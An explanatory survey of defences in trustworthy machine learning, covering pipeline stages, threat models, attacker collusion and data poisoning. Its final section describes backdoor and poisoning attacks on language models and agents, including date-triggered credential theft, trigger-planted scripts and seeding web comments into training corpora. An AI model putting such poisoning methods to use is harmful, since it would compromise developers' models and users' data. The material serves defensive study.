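# Defences for trustworthy machine learning: what exists at each pipeline stage, how it is tested, and where the gaps lie

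## Risks, defences and the stages of a machine learning pipeline

Trustworthy machine learning is a field of computer science that studies the security, privacy and fairness of machine learning models. It covers how attackers can manipulate a model or extract information from it, how a model can treat groups of people unequally, and what developers can do about these problems. In this field, a risk is a way in which a model can be harmed or cause harm. A defence is a technique that reduces one risk or detects when it has occurred.

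Much of this research concerns classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, one of a fixed set of labels. Generative models, which produce text or images, face most of the same risks in somewhat different forms.

### How a model is made and used

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train a classifier, developers collect correctly labelled examples. A loss function measures how far the model's answer for each example is from the label. An algorithm called gradient descent then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. It repeats this over many passes through the data. Developers hold some examples back as a test set because a model can do well on examples it has already seen but badly on new ones, which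 is called overfitting.

Defences can enter this process at four points. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026), a framework for running several defences in one pipeline, defines each stage by the inputs and outputs of the defences used there.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What a defence can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | a dataset | a dataset | the examples |
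| During training | a dataset and a model design | a trained model | the training objective or the gradient steps |
| After training | a trained model and a dataset | a modified model | the parameters, by deleting some or training a little further |
| In deployment | a model and the inputs users send | predictions | queries on the way in, answers on the way out |

The output of one stage is the input to the next, so a defence that cleans a dataset can leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

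Papers on defences often use "pre-training" for the stage before training, but in work on language models it means the first and largest round of training. Some researchers count three stages instead of four. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) group everything that happens once a model exists under "post-training", which therefore includes both defences that delete parameters and defences that screen users' queries.

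### The main risks

Evasion attacks target a trained model. The attacker slightly changes an input to create an adversarial example, which the model gets wrong. The attacker usually searches for the change that most increases the model's loss within a fixed size limit. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, altered images have made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards.

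In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples. The aim may be to make the model perform worse or to plant a backdoor. To plant a backdoor, the attacker puts a small pattern, called the trigger, on some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The resulting model behaves normally except on images with the trigger. When Duddu and colleagues put a white patch of five by five pixels on a tenth of the training images, their undefended classifiers gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of test images with the patch.

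In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data by exploiting models' tendency to respond differently to examples they trained on. Membership alone can be sensitive. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), give the examples of people on a dating app and people with health conditions. They also list three related attacks. Data reconstruction recovers whole training records, attribute inference recovers a hidden trait such as a person's race, and distribution inference recovers facts about the whole dataset, such as the proportion of women in it.

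In model extraction, an attacker queries a model that its owner offers as a service, records the answers and trains a copy on them. The attacker pays for the queries rather than for the data collection and training that the owner paid for. An attacker may also steal the model's parameters directly, and researchers group both cases as unauthorised model ownership.

A model can treat groups unfairly even without an attacker. A hiring model might reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men because it was trained on past hiring decisions in which employers did the same. The training algorithm can also introduce such a gap.

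### The families of defences

Each of these risks has attracted its own family of techniques, and the families differ in which of the four stages they cover.

Evasion robustness covers defences against evasion. The best known, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly, minimising the loss on the worst nearby version of each example. Other defences clean or check inputs as they arrive. A few defences, such as randomised smoothing, come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a given size will alter the model's answer.

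Most poisoning defences rely on poisoned examples being unusual. Developers can remove outliers from the dataset before training. If the model already exists, they can fine-tune it (train it briefly on data they trust) or prune it (delete the parameters that respond distinctively to poisoned inputs).

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one training record. It has an exact definition. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ by a single record, and a training method M. The method is differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

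Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

where ε is the privacy budget and δ a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. With ε = 1.36 the factor e^ε is about 3.9: leaving δ aside, one person's presence in the data can make any outcome at most 3.9 times as likely. With ε = 2.89 the factor is already about 18. The usual way to train under such a limit is DP-SGD, which clips the gradient that each record contributes and then adds random noise. An attacker who tries to infer membership or reconstruct a record has correspondingly less to go on.

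Watermarking and fingerprinting give a model's owner evidence of theft afterwards, but do not prevent it. To watermark a model, the owner plants a signal in it, often a harmless backdoor whose trigger only the owner knows, and later checks whether a suspect model responds to that trigger. To fingerprint a model, the owner measures a trait it already has, such as which inputs fool it, and looks for the same trait in the suspect model. Owners can also watermark datasets. If somebody trains a new model from scratch on the protected data, a dataset watermark should flag that model, but a model watermark should not, because the new model is independent work.

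Group fairness techniques adjust the data, the training objective or the decision thresholds so that a model treats groups alike, by one of several definitions. Demographic parity requires a lender's model to approve men and women at the same rate. Equalised odds requires the rates to match among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not.

Explanation methods belong in the list although no attack corresponds to them. They address opacity, the difficulty of saying why a model gave a particular answer. Some score how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, some identify the training examples that most influenced it, and others describe the smallest change to the input that would have led to a favourable result, which is probably what a rejected loan applicant would want. Explanations can also expose bias by showing that a decision relied on something it should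 not have.

### What defences cost

A model's utility is how well it does its ordinary job. For a classifier, this is usually measured by accuracy, the share of unaltered test examples it labels correctly. Measures for generative models are less direct. For example, perplexity measures how well a language model predicts real text, and the Fréchet inception distance compares generated images with real ones.

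Most defences lower utility, but how much varies considerably. Duddu and colleagues trained small image classifiers with one defence at a time and averaged the results of five runs. The classifiers either recognised ten types of clothing or predicted from a face whether a person was under 30.

| Defence | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 80.3% |
| Adversarial training | 86.9% | 73.4% |
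| Fine-tuning against backdoors | 89.4% | 79.0% |
| Pruning against backdoors | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| DP-SGD (ε = 1.36 and 2.89) | 86.8% | 74.1% |
| Watermark through backdoored data | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| Watermark through the training objective | 80.9% | 66.7% |
| Group fairness penalty | not tested | 76.9% |
| Fingerprinting, explanations | unchanged | unchanged |

The figures come from small networks with settings taken from the literature or library documentation, so they indicate the direction and rough size of effects but are not precise estimates for a large model. Some also vary a lot, such as the 66.7%, which has a standard deviation of ten points.

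Families of defences reduce accuracy for different reasons. Adversarial training fits the model partly to inputs that ordinary users never send. A fairness penalty means that training no longer pursues accuracy alone, and pruning may delete parameters that the ordinary task was using. In the 2023 systematisation, Duddu and colleagues point out that classifiers need to memorise unusual training records to reach high accuracy on test data. Differential privacy and outlier removal mute or discard such records, so they remove something useful along with the danger. Fingerprinting does not affect accuracy because it leaves the model unchanged, and backdoor watermarks reduce it only slightly because they mark only part of the data. Training on transformed copies of the images, a simple evasion defence, tends to raise accuracy, but Duddu and colleagues dropped it from their tests after finding that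 it gave no effective protection on their datasets.

The gain in robustness that accompanies the lost accuracy also varies between datasets. On the clothing images, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unmodified images by about four points and raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 8% to 77%. On the faces, it lowered accuracy on unmodified images by seven points and raised accuracy on adversarial examples from zero to only 37%.

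Even the loss of usefulness from a defence is hard to measure for language models, because people use them for an open-ended range of tasks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe and useless. A safety score is close to meaningless without some measure of usefulness.

### One risk, one defence

Nearly every number of this kind comes from research on a single risk. The field grew that way because its early problems were narrow and easy to score. For example, an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, and the score was accuracy on the altered images. Rando and colleagues note that resisting such small changes was always necessary but not sufficient for robustness, but it let researchers compare methods. After a run of faulty evaluations, robustness researchers set up public leaderboards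 with preset attacks and a common framework, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Privacy and fairness researchers considered different attackers, or none, and used other data and measures.

Research on trustworthy machine learning split into separate specialities, each with a standard attack, defence and metric. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a survey by Han, Yao and colleagues (2025), refers to "commonly isolated research problems". The software is similarly divided. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, surveyed 11 libraries of attacks and defences before writing their own. The most complete libraries covered security, privacy or fairness well enough, but none covered all three.

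Specialisation made results comparable within a speciality, but it did not necessarily solve the problems. Rando and colleagues consider even the small-perturbation problem largely unsolved after a decade of work. A defence from one speciality also may not work on another's data. Duddu and colleagues had to discard three techniques, one for privacy and two for fairness, because the techniques were designed for tables of records and did not work on images.

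A deployed model faces several risks at once. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its patients' scans and sells access to it. A competitor could use the model's answers to copy it, and an insurer might want to know whose scans it was trained on. If some of the scans came from outside the hospital, somebody may have tampered with them. The classifier may also work less well for patients of one sex.

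Attackers can also help one another. *SoK*, a systematisation of such collusion (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker who sends a model thousands of queries in search of one adversarial example and normally throws the other answers away. Another attacker could use those answers to train a copy of the model, so the two could trade or share the cost of the queries. Similarly, poisoned data can make a model memorise more, which makes membership inference easier.

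In the talk *Trustworthy Deployment of Machine Learning Systems*, Duddu argues that good defences against individual risks are not enough. A defence can increase a risk it was not designed to address, or undo another defence. Adversarial training, for example, increases the risk of membership inference and tends to remove watermarks that rely on backdoors.

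## Deciding what to defend and where defences exist

Before choosing defences, developers need a threat model, a written description of the attackers a system should withstand. It records who each attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access. These details help determine which defences are worth using, because a defence that stops a stranger who can make only a few queries may do nothing against someone who supplies training data.

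### Writing a threat model

Deciding what to defend starts with a list of everyone who comes into contact with the model. In their 2026 study of collusion, Duddu and colleagues distinguish eight roles: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client. One person can hold several roles, and an attacker can hold any of them. For example, a small team that downloads a ready-made network from a public site depends on a model provider and a code provider it has never met.

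Each attacker then needs an aim specific enough for a tester to check whether the attack succeeded. "Make the classifier give label A to any image with a white square in the corner" is specific enough because a tester can count how often it happens, whereas "harm the classifier" is too vague.

The next entry is access, which for a client means how many queries they may send and whether they get back only the winning label, the few most likely labels, or a probability for every label. Security researchers also separate malicious attackers, who tamper with something, from honest-but-curious ones, who use a service as intended but work out things its owner did not mean to reveal. Duddu and colleagues count membership inference and model extraction among the attacks an honest-but-curious client can carry out, so a company that only looks for malformed queries will probably miss both.

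Attackers differ in what they know about the model and the data. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, a grey-box attacker also knows something about its internals, such as the network design, and a white-box attacker has the parameters. Attackers may also hold data that resembles the training data or partly overlaps with it. Duddu and colleagues require at least one query that returns only a label for evasion or membership inference, and more queries for model extraction. More queries, fuller answers or overlapping data make each attack more effective.

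Attackers also learn more about a system over time. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of security in the automated pipelines that companies use to build and run models, describes how this typically happens. Attackers start with conference papers, engineering blogs and public interfaces. They then learn about the company's software and data pipelines through leaked documents or stolen credentials, and an administrator's account can give them the model itself. Even without inside access, they can practise their attacks on public models and datasets that resemble the target. It is therefore safer to assume that attackers know more than they probably do today, particularly when choosing a defence that developers cannot change without retraining the model.

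Finally, a threat model should state what it leaves out, so that somebody else can take responsibility for it. For example, Sharma and colleagues leave attackers who tamper with published research code out of Landseer's threat model. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a company that installs the same code on its servers has to consider such attackers.

### A company that sells predictions

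Suppose a company trains an image classifier to recognise skin conditions, using photographs that customers upload with their doctor's diagnosis. It sells predictions through an online interface that returns a label and a probability. Its threat model might begin with four attackers.

| Attacker | Aim | Access | Where the attack enters | Where the main defences act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who uploads marked photographs with false diagnoses | Any photograph with the mark gets the label they chose | Their own uploads | Before training | Before, during or after training |
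| A customer who retouches a photograph | A wrong diagnosis, perhaps to claim for a treatment | Queries | In deployment | During training |
| An insurer who has a photograph of an applicant | To learn whether it was in the training data | Queries, and the photograph | In deployment | During training |
| A competitor | A working copy of the classifier | Thousands of queries, and its own photographs | In deployment | At any stage, but mostly as evidence of theft |

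The last two columns often differ. The retoucher and the insurer act only once the service is running, but they exploit properties that the model acquired in training. The standard defence against the insurer's attack is training with DP-SGD, so if the company discovers the attack a year after release, using that defence means training the model again. The poisoned uploads arrive at the start but have no visible effect until somebody submits a photograph with the mark. Before then, the company can screen the uploads, change how it trains, or repair the finished model.

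The company can only add defences at the stages it controls. If it had bought a finished classifier from a supplier, it could not change the training and would have to ask what the supplier had done about retouched photographs and membership inference.

The classifier may also be less accurate on dark skin because few customers with dark skin uploaded photographs. Nobody is attacking the model in this case, so the threat model has no row for it, and the company has to add it to its list of risks separately.

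### Defences by family and stage

Sharma and colleagues list published techniques by family and pipeline stage. Duddu and colleagues, in their work on combining defences, describe the usual variants of each family. The table below gives a typical kind of defence for each stage and the number of techniques Sharma and colleagues list there.

| Family | Before training | During training | After training | In deployment |
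|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion robustness | transformed copies of images (1) | adversarial training (3) | an added network that cleans inputs (2) | checks for altered inputs (0) |
| Poisoning defences | outlier removal (3) | training that tolerates wrong labels (1) | fine-tuning, pruning (1) | none (0) |
| Differential privacy | synthetic data (3) | DP-SGD (2) | noise added to the finished model (1) | noise at prediction time (1) |
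| Model watermarks | backdoored examples (1) | a changed training objective (4) | fine-tuning that adds a mark (1) | a few altered answers (1) |
| Data watermarks | marked examples (1) | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) |
| Fingerprinting | none (0) | an embedded identifier (1) | none (0) | measuring existing traits (3) |
| Group fairness | adjusted data (2) | a fairness penalty (2) | none (0) | adjusted thresholds (1) |
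| Explanations | none (0) | self-explaining models (1) | none (0) | scores for parts of an input (2) |
| Total | 11 | 14 | 5 | 8 |

Sharma and colleagues report a total of 35, but their list has 37 entries. The counts here add up to 38 because DP-SGD appears at two stages. Stage labels are partly a matter of judgement. Sharma and colleagues place two model watermarks from 2017 and 2018 in the training stage, while Duddu and colleagues place the same two before training, grouped with the watermarks that enter through the data. Duddu and colleagues also count fine-tuning against backdoors as part of training, although it needs an existing model.

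A filled cell does not mean that the defence works. Duddu and colleagues sort eight families of defence into three stages and name a variant for 18 of the 24 combinations, but they included only 11 in their experiments. They dropped input cleaning and outlier removal because earlier research had found them not robust. They also left out noise added after training, which requires a simpler training objective than neural networks have. Four more failed on their image datasets, including the three designed for tables of records. For evasion, differential privacy and group fairness, only the variant that acts during training was left. Sharma and colleagues kept an outlier filter and an input-cleaning network in their software, so a defence's inclusion there is not evidence that it withstands a determined attacker.

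Several cells in the table are empty because of how each family of defences works. Fingerprinting generally needs an existing model to measure. The one exception in the table embeds an identifier during training, which makes it closer to a watermark. All the data watermarks that Duddu and colleagues found act before training, as one would expect, because someone who publishes a dataset controls the data but not how others train on it. Most explanation methods need a finished model to explain. Researchers are unlikely to fill these cells, and developers don't need them filled.

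Distribution inference is a more serious gap, because no family in the table protects against it with a guarantee. Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, but changing the share of women in a dataset from 45% to 55% changes one record in ten. Formal definitions of distribution privacy exist for database queries, where noise hides which of two populations the data came from. In their 2023 systematisation, Duddu and colleagues called adapting this approach to machine learning an open problem and left it out of their list of defences. Attribute inference is slightly better covered. In their work on combining defences, Duddu and colleagues cite a result in which group fairness also protected the sensitive attribute, so a company may get some protection from a defence it wanted anyway.

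Other gaps probably come from the sample. Neither inventory has a defence against poisoning in deployment, although a filter could check incoming photographs for triggers, and Sharma and colleagues' definition of the deployment stage includes filters that block malicious queries. The zero for evasion in deployment arises because they put input cleaning under another stage. Their list is also old: 22 of the 37 techniques date from 2017 to 2019, and none is later than 2023. It centres on image classifiers, so it has almost nothing on defences for chatbots or image generators. The table is therefore not evidence that language models lack defences against jailbreaks.

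### What other taxonomies include

Published taxonomies are a useful check on a threat model because each emphasises different risks. The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues separates predictive from generative systems. It then sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, a structure close to that of the procedure above. It covers all four of the company's attackers and classes model extraction as a privacy attack. It discusses mitigations attack by attack, which suits someone who already knows which attack worries them but is less convenient for someone who has a finished model and wants to know what they can still do.

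*Towards Secure MLOps* starts from the company's infrastructure. It draws on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and groups the places an attacker can reach into three families:

- Design and setup covers accounts, permissions, passwords and code repositories.
- Model development and evaluation covers data pipelines, notebooks and training jobs.
- Operations covers the public interface, monitoring and updates.

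The company's table omits attackers who exploit weaknesses in its wider computer systems. Attackers once uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Many users' computers installed it automatically during updates, and it sent their system information and login keys to the attackers. In a simulated attack on Microsoft's Azure machine learning service, testers started with compromised credentials, gained administrator rights, corrupted the model's outputs and extracted training data. Adversarial training and DP-SGD would not have helped in either case, because neither attack relied on how the model had learned. The company therefore needs ordinary computer security as well as the defences in the table.

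*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) is about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. It sorts attacks by the direction of influence between data and models. Poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks go from data to model. Membership inference and training data extraction go from model to data, and model copying goes from model to model. The fourth class, from data to data, includes removing watermarks from images and text. Lists of risks tend to omit such attacks on defences. The scheme is awkward for planning by stage because it groups poisoning, which happens before training, with jailbreaks, which happen in deployment. The paper also leaves out classical adversarial examples because other surveys cover them well, so it does not include the company's retoucher.

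All three classify attacks. None has a natural place for a classifier that works worse on dark skin when nobody is attacking it.

### Attackers who help each other

A threat model with one row per attacker still assumes that the attackers work alone. Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), a summary of several years of research, treats collusion as a third kind of interaction that developers overlook, along with the side effects of defences and the conflicts between them. The study of collusion by Duddu and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) is the first attempt to predict when one attack will strengthen another.

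Collusion works differently depending on when the first attack happens. An attacker who poisons the training data changes the model, which may then memorise more and vary more in how it responds to different groups of people. Several later attacks exploit these properties. If both attackers query a finished model, the model stays the same, but one may give the other a stolen copy to practise on, some recovered training records, or an estimate of the dataset's make-up.

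Developers can use a simple rule to predict whether two attacks can collude. They look for a factor that the first attack changes and that also affects the second, such as how closely the attacker's data resembles the training data. If the change helps the second attack, the two can collude. If it hinders the second attack, collusion is unlikely. The rule doesn't apply if the attacks share no factor.

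Duddu and colleagues checked the rule against 40 earlier papers and then ran experiments on five untested pairs. The rule predicted that the first attack would help in four of those pairs.

| First attack | Second attack | What the researchers measured | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Distribution inference | Accuracy in telling a 45% share of one group from 55%, celebrity faces | 70.0% | 98.0–99.0% |
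| Model extraction | Distribution inference | The same, on another set of faces | 55.0% | 91.5–93.0% |
| Data reconstruction | Distribution inference | Accuracy in telling a 50% share from 90%, celebrity faces | 63.4% | 87.7% |
| Data reconstruction | Attribute inference | Area under the curve (50% is guessing), celebrity faces | 69.3% | 74.0% |
| Data reconstruction | Membership inference | Share of members found at a false alarm rate of 0.01, first image set | 1.5% | 3.5% at best |
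| Data reconstruction | Membership inference | The same, on a second image set | 2.5% | 2.8% at best |

Model extraction makes distribution inference much more accurate. In distribution inference, the attacker trains shadow models, which are stand-ins for the target, on datasets of two known make-ups and learns how the resulting models differ. When the attacker trained the shadow models without querying the target, the attack was often little better than chance. When the shadow models imitated the target's answers, the attack was nearly always right, even if their network design differed from the target's. Both attacks needed only the black-box access that every client of the company has.

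The results for data reconstruction are less worrying for this company because it sells only predictions and does not expose its gradients. The researchers assumed an attacker with white-box access who could see gradients, as can happen in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model. The gain for membership inference is also tiny on the second image set, at about three more photographs in a test with 1,000 members. Replacing half of the attacker's data with reconstructed images gave the best result on both sets. Replacing three quarters gave a worse result, which the researchers attribute to errors in the reconstructions.

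In the remaining pair, the rule correctly predicted that poisoning would not help model extraction. With a budget of 25,000 queries on a 100-class image dataset, a copy agreed with its original on 67% of test images when the original was clean, and on 40% when 5% of the original's training data was poisoned. However, poisoning also cut the original's accuracy from 62% to 34%, and the copy may have been poor mainly for that reason. The result is therefore a weak test of the proposed explanation, that copies fail to learn the rare records which poisoning adds. Wang and Luan cite separate work in which backdoors also made a model harder to copy, so the direction of the effect is at least plausible.

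A bigger weakness is that the rule hardly distinguishes between pairs of attacks on a finished model. Duddu and colleagues consider six such attacks, and the rule predicts possible collusion in all 30 ordered pairs. Earlier papers had covered 12 of these pairs, and the new experiments covered four more. A developer can use the rule to see how two attacks might connect, but has to test them to find the size of the effect, which ranged from negligible to decisive in the experiments.

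The practical step for the company is to add a column to its threat model showing what each attack yields and who could use it. The retoucher's failed attempts are useful to the competitor, who needs the classifier's answers. The competitor's copy is useful to the retoucher, who can rehearse on it without sending queries that the company might notice, and to the insurer, who can use it as a shadow model. The copy would also let somebody estimate what share of the company's customers belong to a particular ethnic group. That attacker was not in the original table, and the company has no defence with a guarantee against them. Rate limits on queries, which look like a minor measure against copying, may therefore be more useful than they appear from their own row in the table.

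Collusion also matters when researchers test combinations of defences. Sharma and colleagues assume that combining threats creates no new class of attack beyond those the corresponding defences already address. The collusion experiments used only known attacks, so they do not refute this assumption. But they show that a defence that passed its test against a lone attacker may face a much stronger version of the same attack when attackers collude.

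Stronger attackers sometimes have less reason to collude. An insider who already has the parameters gains nothing from a stolen copy, and someone who holds the whole training set does not need another attacker to reconstruct it. Duddu and colleagues revised their rule to count only the factors that the second attacker still lacks. The company therefore has to work out what each attacker knows before it looks for pairs, and look again whenever that changes, for example after it publishes its network design.

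## Keeping poisoned data out and cleaning a poisoned model

One attacker in the skin-condition company's threat model uploads marked photographs with false diagnoses. If the company trains on them, its classifier will probably contain a backdoor. The company can act at any of the four pipeline stages, but each defence relies on an assumption about what poisoned records look like or on data that nobody has tampered with.

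### How a backdoor gets into a model

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the attack on images of handwritten digits. They copied some training images, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where ordinary images are always dark, and changed the label, for example from 1 to 5. Then they trained a network on both the originals and the copies. Training lowers the loss on every example, and only the bright pixel predicts the false label, so the network learned to read digits normally and to answer 5 when a 1 had the pixel.

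The researchers repeated this for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. On images with the pixel, the network gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time.

Clean test accuracy does not reveal the backdoor because the test set contains no triggers. A tester would have to try the right trigger, which only the attacker knows. Gu and colleagues also trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a yellow square the size of a sticky note. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without poisoned data, but it misclassified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. When they stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with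 95% confidence.

### How many poisoned records it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large datasets protect large models by diluting the poison, as the earlier practice of describing poisoning as a percentage of the training data had suggested. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and a run of random word fragments, to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger.

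The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may be why the extra clean text did not protect them. Raising the number of clean records from 1,000 to 100,000 in fine-tuning also made little difference to the attack.

The number stays nearly constant as models grow, but it differs between backdoors. Two studies planted harmful actions in agents, which are language models that run commands on a user's computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned the text used to train models from scratch, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) poisoned only the fine-tuning data.

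| Study | Parameters | Planted behaviour | Poisoned records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running an attacker's script after a rare string | 2,500 | Worked on 1.4% of prompts |
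| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running an attacker's script after a rare string | About 500,000 | Worked on 20.0% of prompts |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | 4 billion | Uploading the user's credentials once the date reaches 2026 | Under 750 | Never worked |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | 4 billion | Uploading the user's credentials once the date reaches 2026 | From about 1,000 | Often worked |

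The figures from Hu and colleagues come from one training run at each level, and they counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the script in at least one of 32 attempts. Their attack was much stronger when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. With that trigger and about 500,000 poisoned documents, it worked on 92.7% of prompts for the model with 4 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion.

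Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned and clean records separately over 161 runs. Attacks with fewer than 750 poisoned records never worked, even when those records made up nearly half the data. Too many poisoned records were also a problem for the attacker, because the backdoor often activated without its trigger. When poisoned records outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 backdoored models avoided this, compared with 31 of 36 otherwise.

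None of these counts is a safe limit. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned records were enough to reliably backdoor a small add-on to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer sufficed at 7 billion. Attack success also depends on which poisons are used. With the model, the clean data and the number of poisons fixed, it ranged from 3% to 80% in *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026). Most evaluations pick poisons at random, so they understate what a careful attacker could do.

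### Filtering records and tracing sources before training

An outlier filter scores each training record by how unusual it looks and discards the records with the highest scores. The score might be a photograph's distance from the average of its class, or how badly a model trained on all the data fits it. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), this filtering relies on the idea that poisoned records must differ from the rest to have any effect. Filters against backdoors usually compare records by the network's internal activations, because a small patch barely changes the pixels but changes how a poisoned network processes the image.

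The assumption held up well for captioned images from the web. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), researchers poisoned such a dataset, removed the 10% of records that looked most suspicious and retrained the model from scratch. This worked against the backdoor and hardly affected clean performance. For a patch trigger, removing 1% was enough. Real developers do not know how much to remove, but *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for the same kind of data, estimates the amount from the data. Its designers tested it on 19 attack configurations and describe it as useful but not a guarantee.

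Poisoned text can be much harder to spot. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned records hidden among 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset, with each detector set to flag 2% of the records. Most configurations found no poisons. The best scored 0.378 on F1, which combines the share of poisons found with the share of flags that are correct; a perfect filter scores 1. The poisons looked like ordinary training examples on the right subject, so the detectors had little to distinguish them by.

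Attackers can also design poisons to evade a filter, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) demonstrates this against five filters. If a filter estimates the average of each class from the uploaded data, the poisons can shift that average and change which records the filter accepts, as *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) describes.

A clean reference set avoids this problem, and some filters require one. The method in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024), for example, needs a few clean samples from the same distribution as the training data. The skin-condition company could take its own photographs in a clinic. But if customers mostly send dim phone pictures, a filter that compares them with clinic photographs may flag legitimate uploads. The filter in *CBPF*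 (2024) needs no extra clean data.

Developers can also judge records by their source. The company could log which account sent each photograph and limit how many it accepts from one account. It could ask a dermatologist to check the diagnoses, but this would miss clean-label attacks, which make small changes to a record and leave its correct label in place (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Like Oil and Water*). Even a trusted account can supply poisoned data. According to *Towards Secure MLOps*, IBM researchers found that attackers with valid credentials could poison training data on widely used commercial platforms.

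Language model developers have a harder task because strangers write much of the web text they train on. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much poisoned text could enter a training corpus through website comments. In its sample of pages from a large public crawl, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, text extraction kept 71.9% of the injected comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters behind the open dataset Dolma 3. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which is feasible with automated commenting.

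The Dolma filters screen for poor text but do not test for poison. Pages with natural comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with injected comments. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page to see what users have added.

### Discounting suspect records during training

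Developers can look for poisoned records during training, by tracking how the model learns them, instead of deleting records in advance. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues examined EPIc, a method that repeatedly drops records whose gradients are far from those of other records, on the assumption that poisons are hard to learn. Other methods instead assume that a model learns a simple trigger faster than the real task, so they flag the records it learns most easily as possibly poisoned.

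Which assumption holds depends largely on the number of poisoned examples. A trigger on a tenth of the images is easy to learn, but one on only a handful may stay hard to learn throughout training. A developer who chooses one of these methods is therefore guessing how many records the attacker controls.

In federated learning, the server can use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values that participants propose for each parameter and averages the rest. This limits the influence of unusual contributions, much as DP-SGD limits the influence of single records to protect privacy.

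### What filters do to minority groups

Rare but legitimate records also look unusual and are hard to learn. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc on a classifier that sorted celebrity photographs into blond and not blond. Blond men made up 0.9% of the images and poisons 1%. EPIc stopped the backdoor, but it removed blond men at about the same rate as poisons. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers prevented EPIc from removing any minority images. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, was about 94% in both cases and so did not reveal the damage.

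The skin-condition company has few photographs of dark skin, so an outlier filter would probably discard many of them and make its classifier even worse for customers with dark skin.

Some fairness methods can in turn strengthen poisoning attacks, because they find the records that a first model gets wrong and repeat them many times when training a second model. With poisons in the celebrity data, such a method raised attack success to 97.7%, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisons out of the repeated set. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that poisons with false labels tend to have a higher loss than any legitimate group, so any loss threshold that includes the minority records also includes the poisons. Combining EPIc with a fairness method did not solve the problem, because settings strict enough to remove the poisons also removed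 most of the minority records, and looser settings left poisons for the fairness method to amplify.

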